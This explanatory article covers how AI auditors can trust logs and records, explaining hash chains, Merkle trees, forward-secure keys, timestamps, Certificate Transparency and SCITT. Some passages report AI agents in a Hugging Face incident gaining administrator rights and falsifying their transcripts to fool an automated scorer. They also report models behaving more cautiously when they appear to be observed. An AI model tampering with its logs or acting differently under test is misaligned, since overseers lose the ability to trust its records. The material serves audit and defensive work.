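# Integrity and authenticity of records presented to AI auditors

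## What AI auditors are given and how records mislead them

In an AI audit, people examine an AI system, or the company that builds it, and report whether the system is safe, lawful or as the company describes it. Auditors seldom see the events they judge, so they read logs, transcripts, test results and documents offered as evidence of what happened. Most of these records come from the audited company, which has a stake in the verdict. Financial auditors have worked under the same arrangement for far longer, and AI auditors borrow much of their vocabulary from them.

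### Who audits AI, and from what

The evaluators that test the most capable models, often before release, include a nonprofit, METR, and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. METR takes no payment for assessments but accepts model access and usage credits from the companies, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they use and monitor AI. Any of the four could have withdrawn without public notice. Each could also redact non-public details, and METR mentioned redactions only where it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions.

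Accredited auditors, who would be licensed as accountants are, are mostly a proposal. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that as of December 2025 nobody yet audited leading AI companies in the full sense they had in mind, and they recommended an accreditation programme. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, call for government-mandated audits under set standards, which the field lacks. Regulators receive what the law requires companies to file, such as incident reports and compliance certifications.

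In July 2026, roughly 700 AI agents (models that act through software tools) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them on hacking exercises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside researchers learned in six days at OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants incident investigators to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The three researchers had transcripts and interviews, but they could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated.

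Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of access that a company might grant. The main kinds of record follow, with invented examples except where the Hugging Face case supplies a real one:

- System logs: a line showing that at 14:02 an engineer switched off a safety filter for one customer.
- Evaluation results: a spreadsheet of 1,000 dangerous requests, with a score for each of the model's answers.
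- Transcripts: the text of one agent's run, with its commands, their outputs and its reasoning. The investigators at OpenAI read about 1,300, many of them millions of words or word-fragments long.
- Compute records: a table of which training run occupied which chips in May.
- Governance papers: minutes of the board meeting that approved a release.
- Internal messages: an email in which the head of safety objects to the release date.
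- Written representations, which are signed statements by management: OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted.
- Interviews: the investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors primarily need access to people, and that a million documents help them no more than none. The Hugging Face investigation partly supports this. The three researchers could not read 1,300 enormous transcripts, so they gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. METR could not rule out that the model misled them.

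OpenAI also chose what the investigators saw. They had no direct access to its data systems and had to request datasets. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it searched for every agent that had accessed the message board where the agents coordinated, and supplied 1,196 more transcripts, some overlapping with the first set.

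### Four properties of a record

Suppose a company tests a model with 1,000 dangerous requests at a time and logs the number of harmful answers. An auditor receives this log for 3 March:

| Time | Model tested | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | Release version | 037 |
| 14:20 | Release version | 041 |

A record has integrity if it has not changed since it was written, and authenticity if it comes from the person, machine or time it is attributed to. The log has both, because nobody has changed the file since the testing software wrote it, and it comes from the company's test server.

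The log is still a bad guide to 3 March. The company ran a third test at 12:10 with logging switched off and counted 137 harmful answers. The log therefore lacks completeness, which requires a record to include every event that should be in it. At 14:20, the engineers tested a version with an extra filter that customers will never get, but the entry reads "Release version". That entry lacks truthfulness because the event it describes did not happen. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that financial auditors draw a similar line between occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (the record includes every event).

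The Hugging Face transcripts show that a record can have one of these properties and lack another. To measure completeness, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts held a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. But METR estimated that in over 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made the record show one command while a different one ran. Those entries were false when the software wrote them, so a check for later changes would not have caught them.

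### Hashes and digital signatures

Integrity and authenticity are the two properties that mathematics can protect, using two tools. One is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from data. It changes if the data change. A toy hash might start with 7. For each digit of the data, it multiplies the running total by 31, adds the digit, and keeps only the last three digits of the result.

Suppose the company had logged its midday run, with 137 harmful answers:

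- 7 × 31 + 1 = 218
- 218 × 31 + 3 = 6,761, which leaves 761
- 761 × 31 + 7 = 23,598, which leaves 598

An entry that reads 137 has the hash 598. If someone later changes the entry to 037, the same hash function gives 637. An auditor who wrote down the original hash can tell that the entry has changed without having kept a copy of it.

The toy hash function has only 1,000 possible outputs, so a forger could pad a false entry with extra digits until it hashed to 598. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

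However, anyone who can edit the entry can also compute a new hash, and if the old hash is in the same file, a forger can replace both. A digital signature deals with part of this problem. It is a code that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can check. In a toy version of RSA, a common signature scheme, let the test server's secret key be 667 and its public key the pair 3 and 1,111. To sign the hash 598, the server raises it to the power 667, divides by 1,111 and keeps the remainder, 907, as the signature. To check it, the auditor multiplies 907 × 907 × 907, divides by 1,111 and gets the remainder 598, which matches the hash of the entry. If someone had changed the entry to 037, its hash would be 637 and the check would fail.

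Making a new signature for 637 requires the secret number. In this toy example, anyone can factor 1,111 into 11 × 101 and use the factors to work out the secret number. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody can factor in practice.

A valid signature shows the auditor that someone with the secret key signed exactly these data. Usually the signer is the audited company. The company can sign 037 as easily as 137, on the day or a year later, and it can choose not to sign anything about the midday run.

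### Five ways a record misleads

| What happens | Example | Property lost | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered afterwards | An employee changes 137 to 037 in a stored result | Integrity | A log that chains its entries together by their hashes, with the latest hash lodged outside the company |
| Destroyed | A manager deletes the transcripts of a failed test | Completeness | Storage that nobody can overwrite, and legal penalties for destroying evidence |
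| Never made | Staff switch off logging before a risky run | Completeness | An independent record: a second account by a party the company does not control |
| Fabricated | Someone writes minutes for a meeting that never took place | Authenticity, truthfulness or both | Digital signatures, and confirmation directly from the supposed source |
| Truthfully recorded from a staged test | The company tests a more cautious model than the one it sells, and labels it correctly | None | Attestation (a signed statement, by hardware or software, of which code ran), and tests of the product in ordinary use |

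Missing records are the hardest problem for an auditor who sees only the log. Zhao gives a short proof using two possible histories of the same month. In the first, an agent always obeyed company policy, and in the second, it broke the policy once but its log omits that action. The two logs are identical, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict for both. "Complied" would be wrong for the second history and "violated" would be wrong for the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Signing the log more carefully doesn't help, because the signed content is the same in both histories.

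A staged test can mislead an auditor even when its record has all four properties. Volkswagen's diesel cars really did run cleaner on the test bench than on the road. AI models can behave differently under test without anyone arranging it. Krywko reports an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who they seemed to be working for. The models tended to answer more cautiously when that person appeared to be an AI-lab employee. The differences were small on average, but newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person, so an auditor reading the transcript would have little evidence of the effect.

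### Who might falsify a record

Zhao bases trust in a record on who wrote it and who could change it. A safeguard works only against people who cannot bypass it, so an auditor has to decide which people to worry about.

An employee under pressure is the easiest to stop. An engineer who needs a passing result by Friday may be able to edit a spreadsheet but probably cannot access the server's signing key. Signatures and access controls inside the company can therefore prevent the tampering, provided management wants it prevented.

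Management runs those controls, so an auditor cannot rely on them if management is falsifying the records. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose rules govern financial audits in many countries, warns in *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) that management fraud is harder to detect than employee fraud because managers can often manipulate records directly or override the controls that restrain other staff. Guarding against management fraud therefore requires keeping some of the evidence where the company cannot reach it.

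A supplier can also deceive the audited company. If a data vendor delivers invented safety ratings, the company's log will preserve them unaltered, so the remedy is to test what the vendor delivers. Cryptography can confirm that a paid certifier's certificate is authentic, but not that the judgement behind it is sound. As remedies, Brundage and colleagues propose funding the most demanding audits from a source other than the audited company and having a public body oversee the auditors.

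AI agents are now also suspected of tampering with records. The harness, which is the software that runs an agent and calls its tools, usually writes the agent's log too, and an agent that escapes its confines may be able to interfere with it. At least 20% of the agents in the Hugging Face dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases examined, the aim was always to fool an automated scorer rather than people. The successful falsifications that METR found were small, obvious trials. Some agents also realised that they could edit log files within their own working environment, but the investigators were relying on transcripts kept elsewhere. That separation is the main defence, and it appeared to hold. However, agents had already gained administrator rights over the machines that hosted the message board when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators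 thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

### Looking for error and looking for fraud

Accountants distinguish fraud from error by intent. The IAASB defines fraud as an intentional act that uses deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage, and *AS 2401*, a standard from the US audit regulator PCAOB, makes the same distinction. The distinction matters to auditors because checks that work well against error may fail against fraud.

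Mistakes occur regardless of where the auditor will look, so a random sample contains its share of them. An auditor looking for errors in the test log might rescore fifty of the 1,000 answers behind the 10:05 entry, which would expose a faulty scoring script. Rescoring would not reveal the missing midday run. To find it, the auditor has to suspect that someone hid it, ask for the chips' usage records, look for an hour that no entry explains, and question the engineers separately. A falsifier can also predict the routine checks and make sure the entries they cover are flawless.

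How suspicious auditors should be by default is disputed. The older rule let them accept documents as genuine unless they had reason to doubt them. According to Ciferi's *ISA 240 Revised 2024*, a practitioners' guide, the revised fraud standard drops that principle, although the general auditing standard keeps it. The revision applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026 and requires auditors to investigate further if they come to believe a record may not be authentic. In the United States, the SEC's *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* criticises auditors who begin by stressing the limits of their duty and argues that this attitude makes them less likely to detect fraud.

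Most AI audits so far are better suited to finding errors than deception. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, and expect auditors at the lower two to catch mistakes but to be less likely to catch deliberate deception. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers searched the transcripts for entries the agents might have forged, but they relied on OpenAI's attestation, and on having noticed no sign of removal, to judge whether the company had removed anything.

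## Logs that reveal later changes

A forger who changes a log entry can also replace a hash stored beside it, so engineers link entries together so that changing one affects the hashes of others. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. In a Merkle tree, a single top hash depends on every entry beneath it. An auditor who holds the right hash can detect a change to the log, although neither structure prevents the change.

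### The hash chain

The hash of entry number i is

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || entry_i)

where H is a hash function, h_(i−1) is the previous entry's hash, and || means writing one string after the other. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value instead.

Suppose the company logs four test runs on 3 March, including the midday one, and records only the number of harmful answers in each. With the toy hash function from earlier and a starting value of 000, the first hash is H(000037) = 867. Each later hash takes the previous hash followed by the new count, so the second is H(867137) = 699, and the next two are H(699041) = 606 and H(606052) = 576. That evening, someone changes the midday result from 137 to 037.

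| Entry | Time | Harmful answers | Hash in the file | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:05 | 037 | 867 | 867 |
| 2 | 12:10 | 137, changed to 037 | 699 | 738 |
| 3 | 14:20 | 041 | 606 | 840 |
| 4 | 16:30 | 052 | 576 | 216 |

To check the log, an auditor starts from 000 and recomputes every hash. At the second entry the auditor gets 738, but the file has 699. If the forger has also replaced 699 with 738, the mismatch moves to the third entry, where the auditor gets 840 and the file has 606. To remove the mismatch, the forger has to replace every later hash too, which changes the last one from 576 to 216. An auditor who wrote down 576 on 3 March can detect the edit even without keeping anything else.

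Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves that the last hash commits to the whole log. Suppose two different logs of the same length end in the same hash, and we compare them from the end backwards. If the inputs to the last hash differ, two inputs have produced the same output, which is called a collision. If the inputs are the same, the previous hashes also match, and the comparison moves back one entry. Because the logs differ somewhere, the comparison must eventually reach a collision, which nobody can find in practice for SHA-256.

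### Two changes that a chain does not reveal

The proof helps only an auditor who already has the genuine last hash. An insider who edits the midday result and recomputes everything after it produces a file with the hashes 867, 738, 840 and 216, in which every link is correct. This is trivial, since the insider only has to run the company's own logging software over the edited entries.

Removing the last entries is even easier. If someone deletes the 16:30 run, the other three entries still verify and end in 606, which was the log's latest hash for a couple of hours. Nothing in the file shows that a fourth entry existed. To detect either change, an auditor needs a checkpoint, which is a signed statement of the log's length and latest hash. Someone outside the company must have received it before the change.

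### Hash chains in AI audit trails

Several developers have recently built hash chains for AI systems. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, begin with the example of a bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank later considers unsuitable for the customer. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, how engineers had configured it and who had approved it. In many companies, that information is scattered across several systems and email threads.

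Their open-source library puts it in one chained file. Small pieces of code inside the training and serving software add an entry when, for example, a training run starts, an evaluation finishes or the model receives a request. Managers use a command-line tool to add approvals, exceptions to the usual controls, and formal statements about matters such as data licences. An auditor can then see whether a release came before or after its approval.

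The first entry's hash includes the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash. A verifier recomputes the chain and reports how many entries it checked and where the first mismatch is. This check can miss truncation, because a file without its last ten entries contains no mismatch. The auditor would have to know from another source that the count was ten too low. The check can also miss alterations, because the starting word is public and anyone who can write to the file can rebuild the chain. Ojewale and colleagues therefore overstate what the check can do when they write that replaying the chain lets auditors confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. The proposed design does allow for signatures and outside timestamps, which would make both kinds of tampering harder. A developer also has to attach the logging code to each training run, and a run without it leaves no entry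 and no broken link.

Nakrani (2026) measured the time needed to record and verify such a chain in *AuditWeave*. AuditWeave is a small library that records the steps behind an AI-assisted conclusion, from source documents to human sign-off. Recording an event took 22.42 microseconds, 93 times as long as the 0.24 microseconds needed to add it to an ordinary list. The delay is still negligible, because a single call to a model typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Verifying a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds.

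Nakrani also ran 2,000 tampering trials. In each one, the test program built a fresh log, made one change and ran the verifier. The program edited a field, swapped two events, deleted an event or inserted a forged event, with 500 trials of each. The verifier detected every change.

These trials test only the easy case, in which a forger changes something and leaves the later hashes as they were. As Nakrani acknowledges, detection then follows from the chain's design, so the trials mainly check the code for bugs. AuditWeave cannot, on its own, detect tampering by someone who controls the storage and recomputes the chain. At the recording speed measured for the largest log, rebuilding 100,000 events would take about four seconds. Nakrani explains that a deletion shows up because it breaks the link to the next event, so deleting the final event leaves no broken link.

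The 100% detection rate gives an auditor very little assurance, because the audited company has the log file, the software and enough time to rebuild the chain after changing entries. Even an unaltered chain will pass verification if the company's entries were false when it wrote them.

### Keys that change with every entry

Signing every hash would stop only a forger who lacks the signing key. The logging machine needs the key to sign, so an intruder who takes over the machine gets both the key and the log. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey (1998) protect entries written before the intrusion by replacing the key after each entry. One of their examples is an electronic wallet, such as a smart card, that keeps its own log and only occasionally connects to a bank's computer.

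The scheme uses a message authentication code, or MAC. This resembles a digital signature, except that the same secret key makes the code and checks it. Logging works as follows:

1. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a starting key, A_0.
2. When the logging machine writes entry j, it adds the entry to a hash chain and uses the key A_j to compute a MAC of the latest chain hash.
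3. It hashes A_j to get the next key, A_(j+1), and then erases A_j.

Anyone with A_2 can compute A_3, but computing A_2 from A_3 is impractical. Suppose an opening entry uses A_0 and the runs on 3 March use A_1 to A_4. If an intruder takes over the machine at 15:00, after the third run, the only key in its memory is A_4. To change the midday result, the intruder would need A_2 to make a new MAC, and A_2 no longer exists on the machine. Cryptographers call this property forward security, meaning that a stolen key can't be used to forge entries made before the theft. The trusted machine still has A_0, so it can compute all the keys and check every MAC.

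The scheme also reveals whether entries are missing from the end of a log. A complete log must finish with a closing entry. An intruder who cut the log off after the first run would need A_2 to write a valid closing entry there, so the trusted machine would detect that the log was incomplete, but it could not recover the missing entries.

The intruder has the current key from the moment of the break-in and can log anything, which Schneier and Kelsey regard as the main limitation. A careful intruder might leave the old entries alone, keep the log running normally and, hours later, add entries about an attack that never happened. Kelsey warned in a mailing-list message, quoted by Travis H. (2006) in *Interesting bit of a quote*, that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

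In *Sealing the Window*, Mishra and Sekar tested publicly available attacks on three recent Linux vulnerabilities, and each gave full control of the machine within 15 milliseconds. New log records can wait in memory for far longer before they reach storage, about 100 milliseconds in one of the faster existing systems, so an intruder could erase the record of the break-in itself. Their system, WinSeal, sends records to a remote server in under 10 milliseconds and can also protect each record with a code computed from its own key. These codes slowed demanding test programs by a further 5.5%. WinSeal assumes that no intruder has full control of the machine when logging starts.

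Forward security does not stop an audited company from rewriting its own log, because the company has full control of the logging machine while the machine holds the first key, A_0. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the logging machine either generates A_0 or receives it from the trusted machine. Either way, the company can copy A_0 before the machine erases it, then hash it repeatedly to derive each later key (A_1, A_2 and so on). Months later, it could change 137 to 037, rebuild the chain and compute MACs that the trusted machine would accept. The scheme depends on the company destroying its old keys, and an auditor cannot confirm from the log that it did.

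Forward security is more useful against an AI agent that gains administrator rights partway through a run. Like the 15:00 intruder, the agent can't rewrite entries logged before it gained access without being detected, provided the company starts the log honestly and the agent can't find a copy of an earlier key.

### Merkle trees

Hash chains also require long proofs. To prove that one entry belongs to a chain, the company must supply everything between that entry and the latest hash. For a random entry in a log of 80 million, that averages 40 million hashes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) proposed a log based on a Merkle tree, in which the proof averaged 3,100 bytes.

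Here is a tree for eight test runs, the four from 3 March and four more from the next day:

```
                          153
                     /           \
              993                     104
            /     \                 /     \
        865         430         958         357
       /   \       /   \       /   \       /   \
     637   598   662   694   608   665   638   724
      |     |     |     |     |     |     |     |
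     037   137   041   052   029   044   038   061
```

The bottom row contains the entries, and the row above it contains their toy hashes. Each higher number is the hash of the two numbers below it, written side by side. For example, H(637598) = 865. The top hash, 153, depends on all eight entries.

Suppose an auditor has the top hash and wants to check that the midday result of 137 is in the log. The company supplies three hashes: 637, 430 and 104. The auditor computes:

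- H(137) = 598
- H(637598) = 865
- H(865430) = 993
- H(993104) = 153

The result matches the top hash, so the entry is in the tree. If the company had shown the auditor 037 instead, the same steps would have given 305. The three supplied hashes are an inclusion proof, the shortest list of hashes an auditor needs to compute the top hash from an entry. The auditor did not need to see the other seven entries, which may contain trade secrets or customers' data.

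Doubling the size of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Eight entries need three hashes because 2³ = 8, and a billion entries need 30 because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof for a billion entries is 960 bytes. Crosby and Wallach's proofs were larger, even for a smaller log, because they also included a path to the latest entry and some search data with each hash.

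Public logs of website certificates, the files browsers use to check a site's identity, have essentially the same structure. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the specification for these logs by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, adds a precaution that the toy tree lacks. The software puts one marker before an entry and a different marker before a pair of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

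### Showing that a log has only grown

An inclusion proof concerns one version of a log. An auditor who returns after a month also needs to know whether the company has rewritten the older part. A consistency proof is a list of hashes showing that an earlier version of the log is the unchanged beginning of a later one.

Suppose the auditor visited on the evening of 3 March, when the log had four entries and its top hash was 993. The log now has eight entries and its top hash is 153. The company supplies one hash, 104, and the auditor computes H(993104) = 153. This matches the current top hash, so the first four entries have not changed. If the company had changed 137 to 037 in the meantime, the hash of the first half would have become 292 and the new top hash 305. The company would then have to find a number that combines with 993 to give 305, which is easy with three-digit toy hashes but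 infeasible with SHA-256.

This proof is unusually short because the four earlier entries fill exactly half of the tree. The proof needs more hashes when the earlier log ended at a point that doesn't divide the tree so evenly. Laurie and colleagues put the maximum at one more than the number of levels, which is 31 hashes for a billion entries.

With a consistency proof, an auditor can detect a rewritten history or missing final entries without downloading the log, but only if the auditor has an old top hash for comparison. Crosby and Wallach stress that a log is not tamper-evident unless somebody checks it. If a company knows that nobody will check a top hash, it can freely alter the entries beneath it. Crosby and Wallach therefore recommend that every published top hash have some chance of being audited. Trees make this practical because auditors can check a random sample, whereas a hash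 chain requires each auditor to obtain every entry eventually.

This kind of logging needs only modest computing power. The prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one core of a 2009-era processor, and digital signatures took up more than 80% of the computation. The thirteen university servers that supplied the test data produced about ten events per second.

A tree can also help an auditor check whether the company has supplied all the relevant entries, which neither kind of proof shows. Crosby and Wallach attach a summary to each point in the tree, and the hashes cover the summaries too. In the example, the summary could be the largest number of harmful answers in any run below that point. Suppose an auditor asks for every run with more than 100. The company supplies the midday run and, for the whole of 4 March, a single hash with the summary 061. Since no run that day exceeded 61,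 the auditor can tell without seeing that day's four entries that the company has left nothing out. The method would not expose a run that the company never recorded.

### Erasing personal data

A log that nobody can change without detection may conflict with privacy law, which can require a company to erase a person's data. Users give chatbots their names, addresses and medical histories, and some of this ends up in logs. Deleting a whole entry from the middle of a hash chain would break the next link.

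Developers usually avoid the problem by putting only a hash of the sensitive content in the chain and storing the content elsewhere. AuditWeave can do this with source documents. Kao replaces all contents with hashes and makes every entry the same size, because even an entry's length may show that it concerns a medical scan and not a short note. When the company deletes the content, the hash stays in the log and the chain still verifies. If another copy turns up later, an auditor can check it against the hash.

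A hash alone may not hide short or predictable data. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, so someone could hash them all and look for a match. To prevent this, the company can combine the data with a long random number before hashing, keep that number with the data, and erase both together.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a system that decides whether an AI agent may use a tool and logs each decision in a hash chain. The system stores the message or tool result encrypted, and the chain covers the decision and a hash of the content. When the retention period ends, the system deletes the encrypted content, marks the row as redacted and adds the redaction to the chain as a new event. An auditor can still verify that the system allowed or refused a particular action, but can no longer read what prompted it.

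A company could abuse this procedure to remove a damaging transcript. The chain would still verify, and the auditor would know that the company had cleared the row, but not what it had contained. One safeguard is to agree in advance on what the company may delete, and Crosby and Wallach use their summaries for this purpose. Suppose the company must keep every run with more than 100 harmful answers. It can delete all four entries from 4 March if it keeps their shared hash and the summary 061, which together prove that it had no duty to keep any of them.

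Using a log of four million events, Crosby and Wallach simulated deleting every event except those from one server. This left 1.92% of the events and let the software discard 95.1% of the tree. The proof that a deletion followed the rule depends on the labels the events had when they entered the log. If an engineer labels a dangerous run as routine, the company can later delete its record and still produce a valid proof.

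## Timestamps and witnesses outside the company

Checkpoints held outside the company can expose a rewritten log. They can also expose a split view, in which the company shows two versions of the same log to different people.

### Two auditors compare checkpoints

Suppose the company hires auditor A to find out why its safety filter fails, and gives A the true log of 3 March. Auditor B works for a regulator, and the company gives B a copy in which it has changed the midday result from 137 to 037. It has also recomputed the hashes in B's copy, so both logs pass verification.

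| | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| Midday result | 137 | 037 |
| Checkpoint on the evening of 3 March | 4 entries, hash 576 | 4 entries, hash 216 |
| Checkpoint after the next morning's run (029) | 5 entries, hash 986 | 5 entries, hash 407 |

If A and B compare their evening checkpoints, they find the same length but different hashes, so the company must have two versions of the log. The company signed both checkpoints, so the auditors can prove this to a court. Neither auditor has to show the other any of the log's contents.

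The next morning's entry is the same in both versions, but the hashes differ because each hash depends on all the entries before it. The company therefore has to maintain both versions indefinitely and hope that the auditors never compare them. If the auditors' checkpoints cover different numbers of entries, the auditors can ask for a consistency proof, which the company cannot produce for two logs that disagree.

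A checkpoint protects only the entries made before it. Until the company hands over the evening checkpoint, it can change the midday result freely.

### Linked timestamps

An auditor's old checkpoint may not persuade anyone else, because the auditor could have written it recently. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) looked for a way to prove when a digital file existed, starting with a service that receives a document's hash, adds the date and signs the result. The service never sees the document, but it could sign a false date for a dishonest customer.

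Their first remedy was to link each certificate to the one before it. For request number n, the service signs

C_n = (n, t_n, id_n, y_n, L_n)

where t_n is the time, id_n is the customer's number and y_n is the document's hash. The last item, L_n, contains the previous request's time, customer number and document hash, together with a hash of the previous link, L_(n−1). The service later tells each customer who made the next request. Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask that next customer for theirs, which must contain y_n, and then continue along the chain.

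The timestamping service cannot backdate a document, because other customers already hold the certificates that would have to include its hash. It cannot postdate one either, because the certificate would need data from requests that have not yet arrived. The remaining attack is to invent a chain of customers longer than any sceptic will check.

Haber and Stornetta's second remedy uses the document's hash to pick customers at random, all of whom must sign the date. If half of all customers would sign a false date and the scheme requires 80 signatures, a forger would have to try about 10²⁴ hashes to find one that selects only accomplices. If 90% were dishonest, the scheme would need about 525 signatures to give the same protection.

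Newspapers offer a simpler defence against an invented chain. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) proposed combining many requests in a Merkle tree and printing its top hash in a newspaper, which libraries would keep on microfilm. Surety, a timestamping company, says on its page *Our Technology* that it does this weekly in The New York Times. One of the inventors said in a talk, covered in NYSSCPA's *Inventors of Blockchain Explain Project's Humble Beginnings, Sound Warnings About Its Future*, that each printed hash depends on every request Surety has received since 1995.

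Haber and Stornetta also suggested that companies timestamp a log of all their documents at the end of each day. By the time a company learned which documents were incriminating, it would be too late to change them. This would work well for an email that looks routine in March and damaging in September, but less well for the midday test, because the engineers could see at once that 137 was a bad result and enter 037 before the evening timestamp.

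### What a timestamp proves

Software can request timestamps in a standard format, RFC 3161, which Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) specified in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*. The customer sends a hash to a timestamping authority. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs them together with the hash, and returns the result. RFC 3161 does not require authorities to link their timestamps, so a dishonest authority, or someone who stole its key, could backdate one.

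If the authority is honest, its timestamp proves that data with this hash existed by the stated time. The data may be much older, since a customer can submit an old file at any time. The authority also cannot tell whether the data are true, because it never receives the document and must not examine the hash beyond checking its length. A log with 037 therefore gets the same kind of timestamp as a log with 137.

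A timestamp also does not show that the company prepared only one version. The company could have both logs timestamped on the evening of 3 March and decide in June which to present. The authority would see two unrelated hashes, and it may not include the customer's identity in either timestamp.

### Certificate Transparency

Publishing every record in one shared log makes it harder to hide a second version of a record. Browser makers and certificate authorities built such a system after a failure of company record-keeping. Certificate authorities are organisations that issue certificates, the signed files that link websites to their public keys.

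In 2011, an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued fraudulent certificates. On 28 August, someone used one of them to intercept Iranian users' connections to Google. DigiNotar had known about the break-in since at least 19 July, as Laurie recounts in *Certificate Transparency*. Investigators found at least 531 fraudulent certificates, but DigiNotar had no record of some of them, so the full number may never be known. The company was bankrupt by 20 September.

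That November, ImperialViolet's *Certificate Transparency* (2011), a blog post by an engineer working with Laurie, set out a plan for public logs. Websites would present proof that their certificates were in a log, and browsers would check the proof. Domain owners would watch the logs for certificates they had not requested.

Google then made the Chrome browser reject certificates that were not in a log, according to transparency.dev, a website about the technology. A certificate authority could still issue a certificate secretly, but an attacker could not use it against Chrome users.

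The logs also help outsiders find certificates that an authority should never have issued. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that looks up websites' numerical addresses. Cloudflare explained in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that it had not given permission, but had no evidence that anyone had abused the certificates. Zhang's *Incident Report* (2025) alerted a public mailing list on 3 September 2025, when three of the certificates were still valid. Fina had issued the first one about eighteen months earlier, so the public log was of little use until someone checked it.

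### Witnesses that countersign

The operator of a public log could itself present a split view, with one version for browsers and another for domain owners. Witnesses can prevent this by comparing versions before anyone relies on them:

1. A witness keeps the last checkpoint that it countersigned.
2. The log's operator sends a new checkpoint and a consistency proof.
3. The witness countersigns only if the proof is valid.
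4. Auditors reject any checkpoint without enough countersignatures.

Suppose there are five witnesses and auditors require four countersignatures. Any two groups of four have at least three members in common, because 4 + 4 − 5 = 3. The operator could get two conflicting versions accepted only if at least three witnesses signed both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. If auditors required only two countersignatures, the operator could use a different pair of witnesses for each version, even if all five were honest.

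Witnesses see only hashes, so a company can use them without revealing trade secrets or customers' data. For the same reason, the witnesses cannot tell whether an entry is true. They also cannot detect a missing entry. Zhao shows that the proof about omitted actions still holds when outsiders keep checkpoints.

### The SCITT standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has extended the idea behind Certificate Transparency to other signed statements. It published the architecture, SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), as a proposed standard in June 2026 (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, 2026). A companion specification for the software interface to a SCITT service was still awaiting publication in July (IETF, *Review request*, 2026).

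Under SCITT, a company signs a statement, such as a test result, and submits it to a transparency service. The service verifies the signature, checks the statement against its published rules, adds it to a log, and returns a receipt proving that the statement is in the log. An auditor can check the receipt without contacting the service. If the statement is sensitive, the company can sign and submit a hash of its contents instead.

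The standard requires that everyone with access to the log see the same statements in the same order, but a corrupt or compromised service, which Birkholz and colleagues allow for, could violate this requirement. Emirdag (2026) therefore overstates the requirement in *SCITT AI Agent Execution*, a proposal to use SCITT for AI agents' records, by treating it as a guarantee against split views. Auditors still need to compare what they receive or rely on witnesses who do.

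Birkholz and colleagues also acknowledge that companies can register false statements, or register only some of their statements. They recommend rejecting any statement that lacks a receipt from a trusted service, much as Chrome rejects unlogged certificates. An attacker has to present a fraudulent certificate to use it. In an AI audit, the rule would work on results that the company wants to show, such as a passed safety test. But the company may want to hide a failed test, and the rule would not expose a test that the company never presents.

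### Anchoring on a public blockchain

A public blockchain is a hash-linked ledger that many independent computers copy and check. A company can publish its checkpoints there, which engineers call anchoring, without first agreeing with anyone on a witness. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a prototype for AI agents. It chains the records of an agent's actions and puts each batch, for example 100 actions, in a Merkle tree. If M_t is the top hash for batch t, the software publishes

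R_t = H(M_t || R_(t−1))

This value is only 32 bytes and reveals nothing about the actions. It includes the previous published value, so a missing batch breaks the chain.

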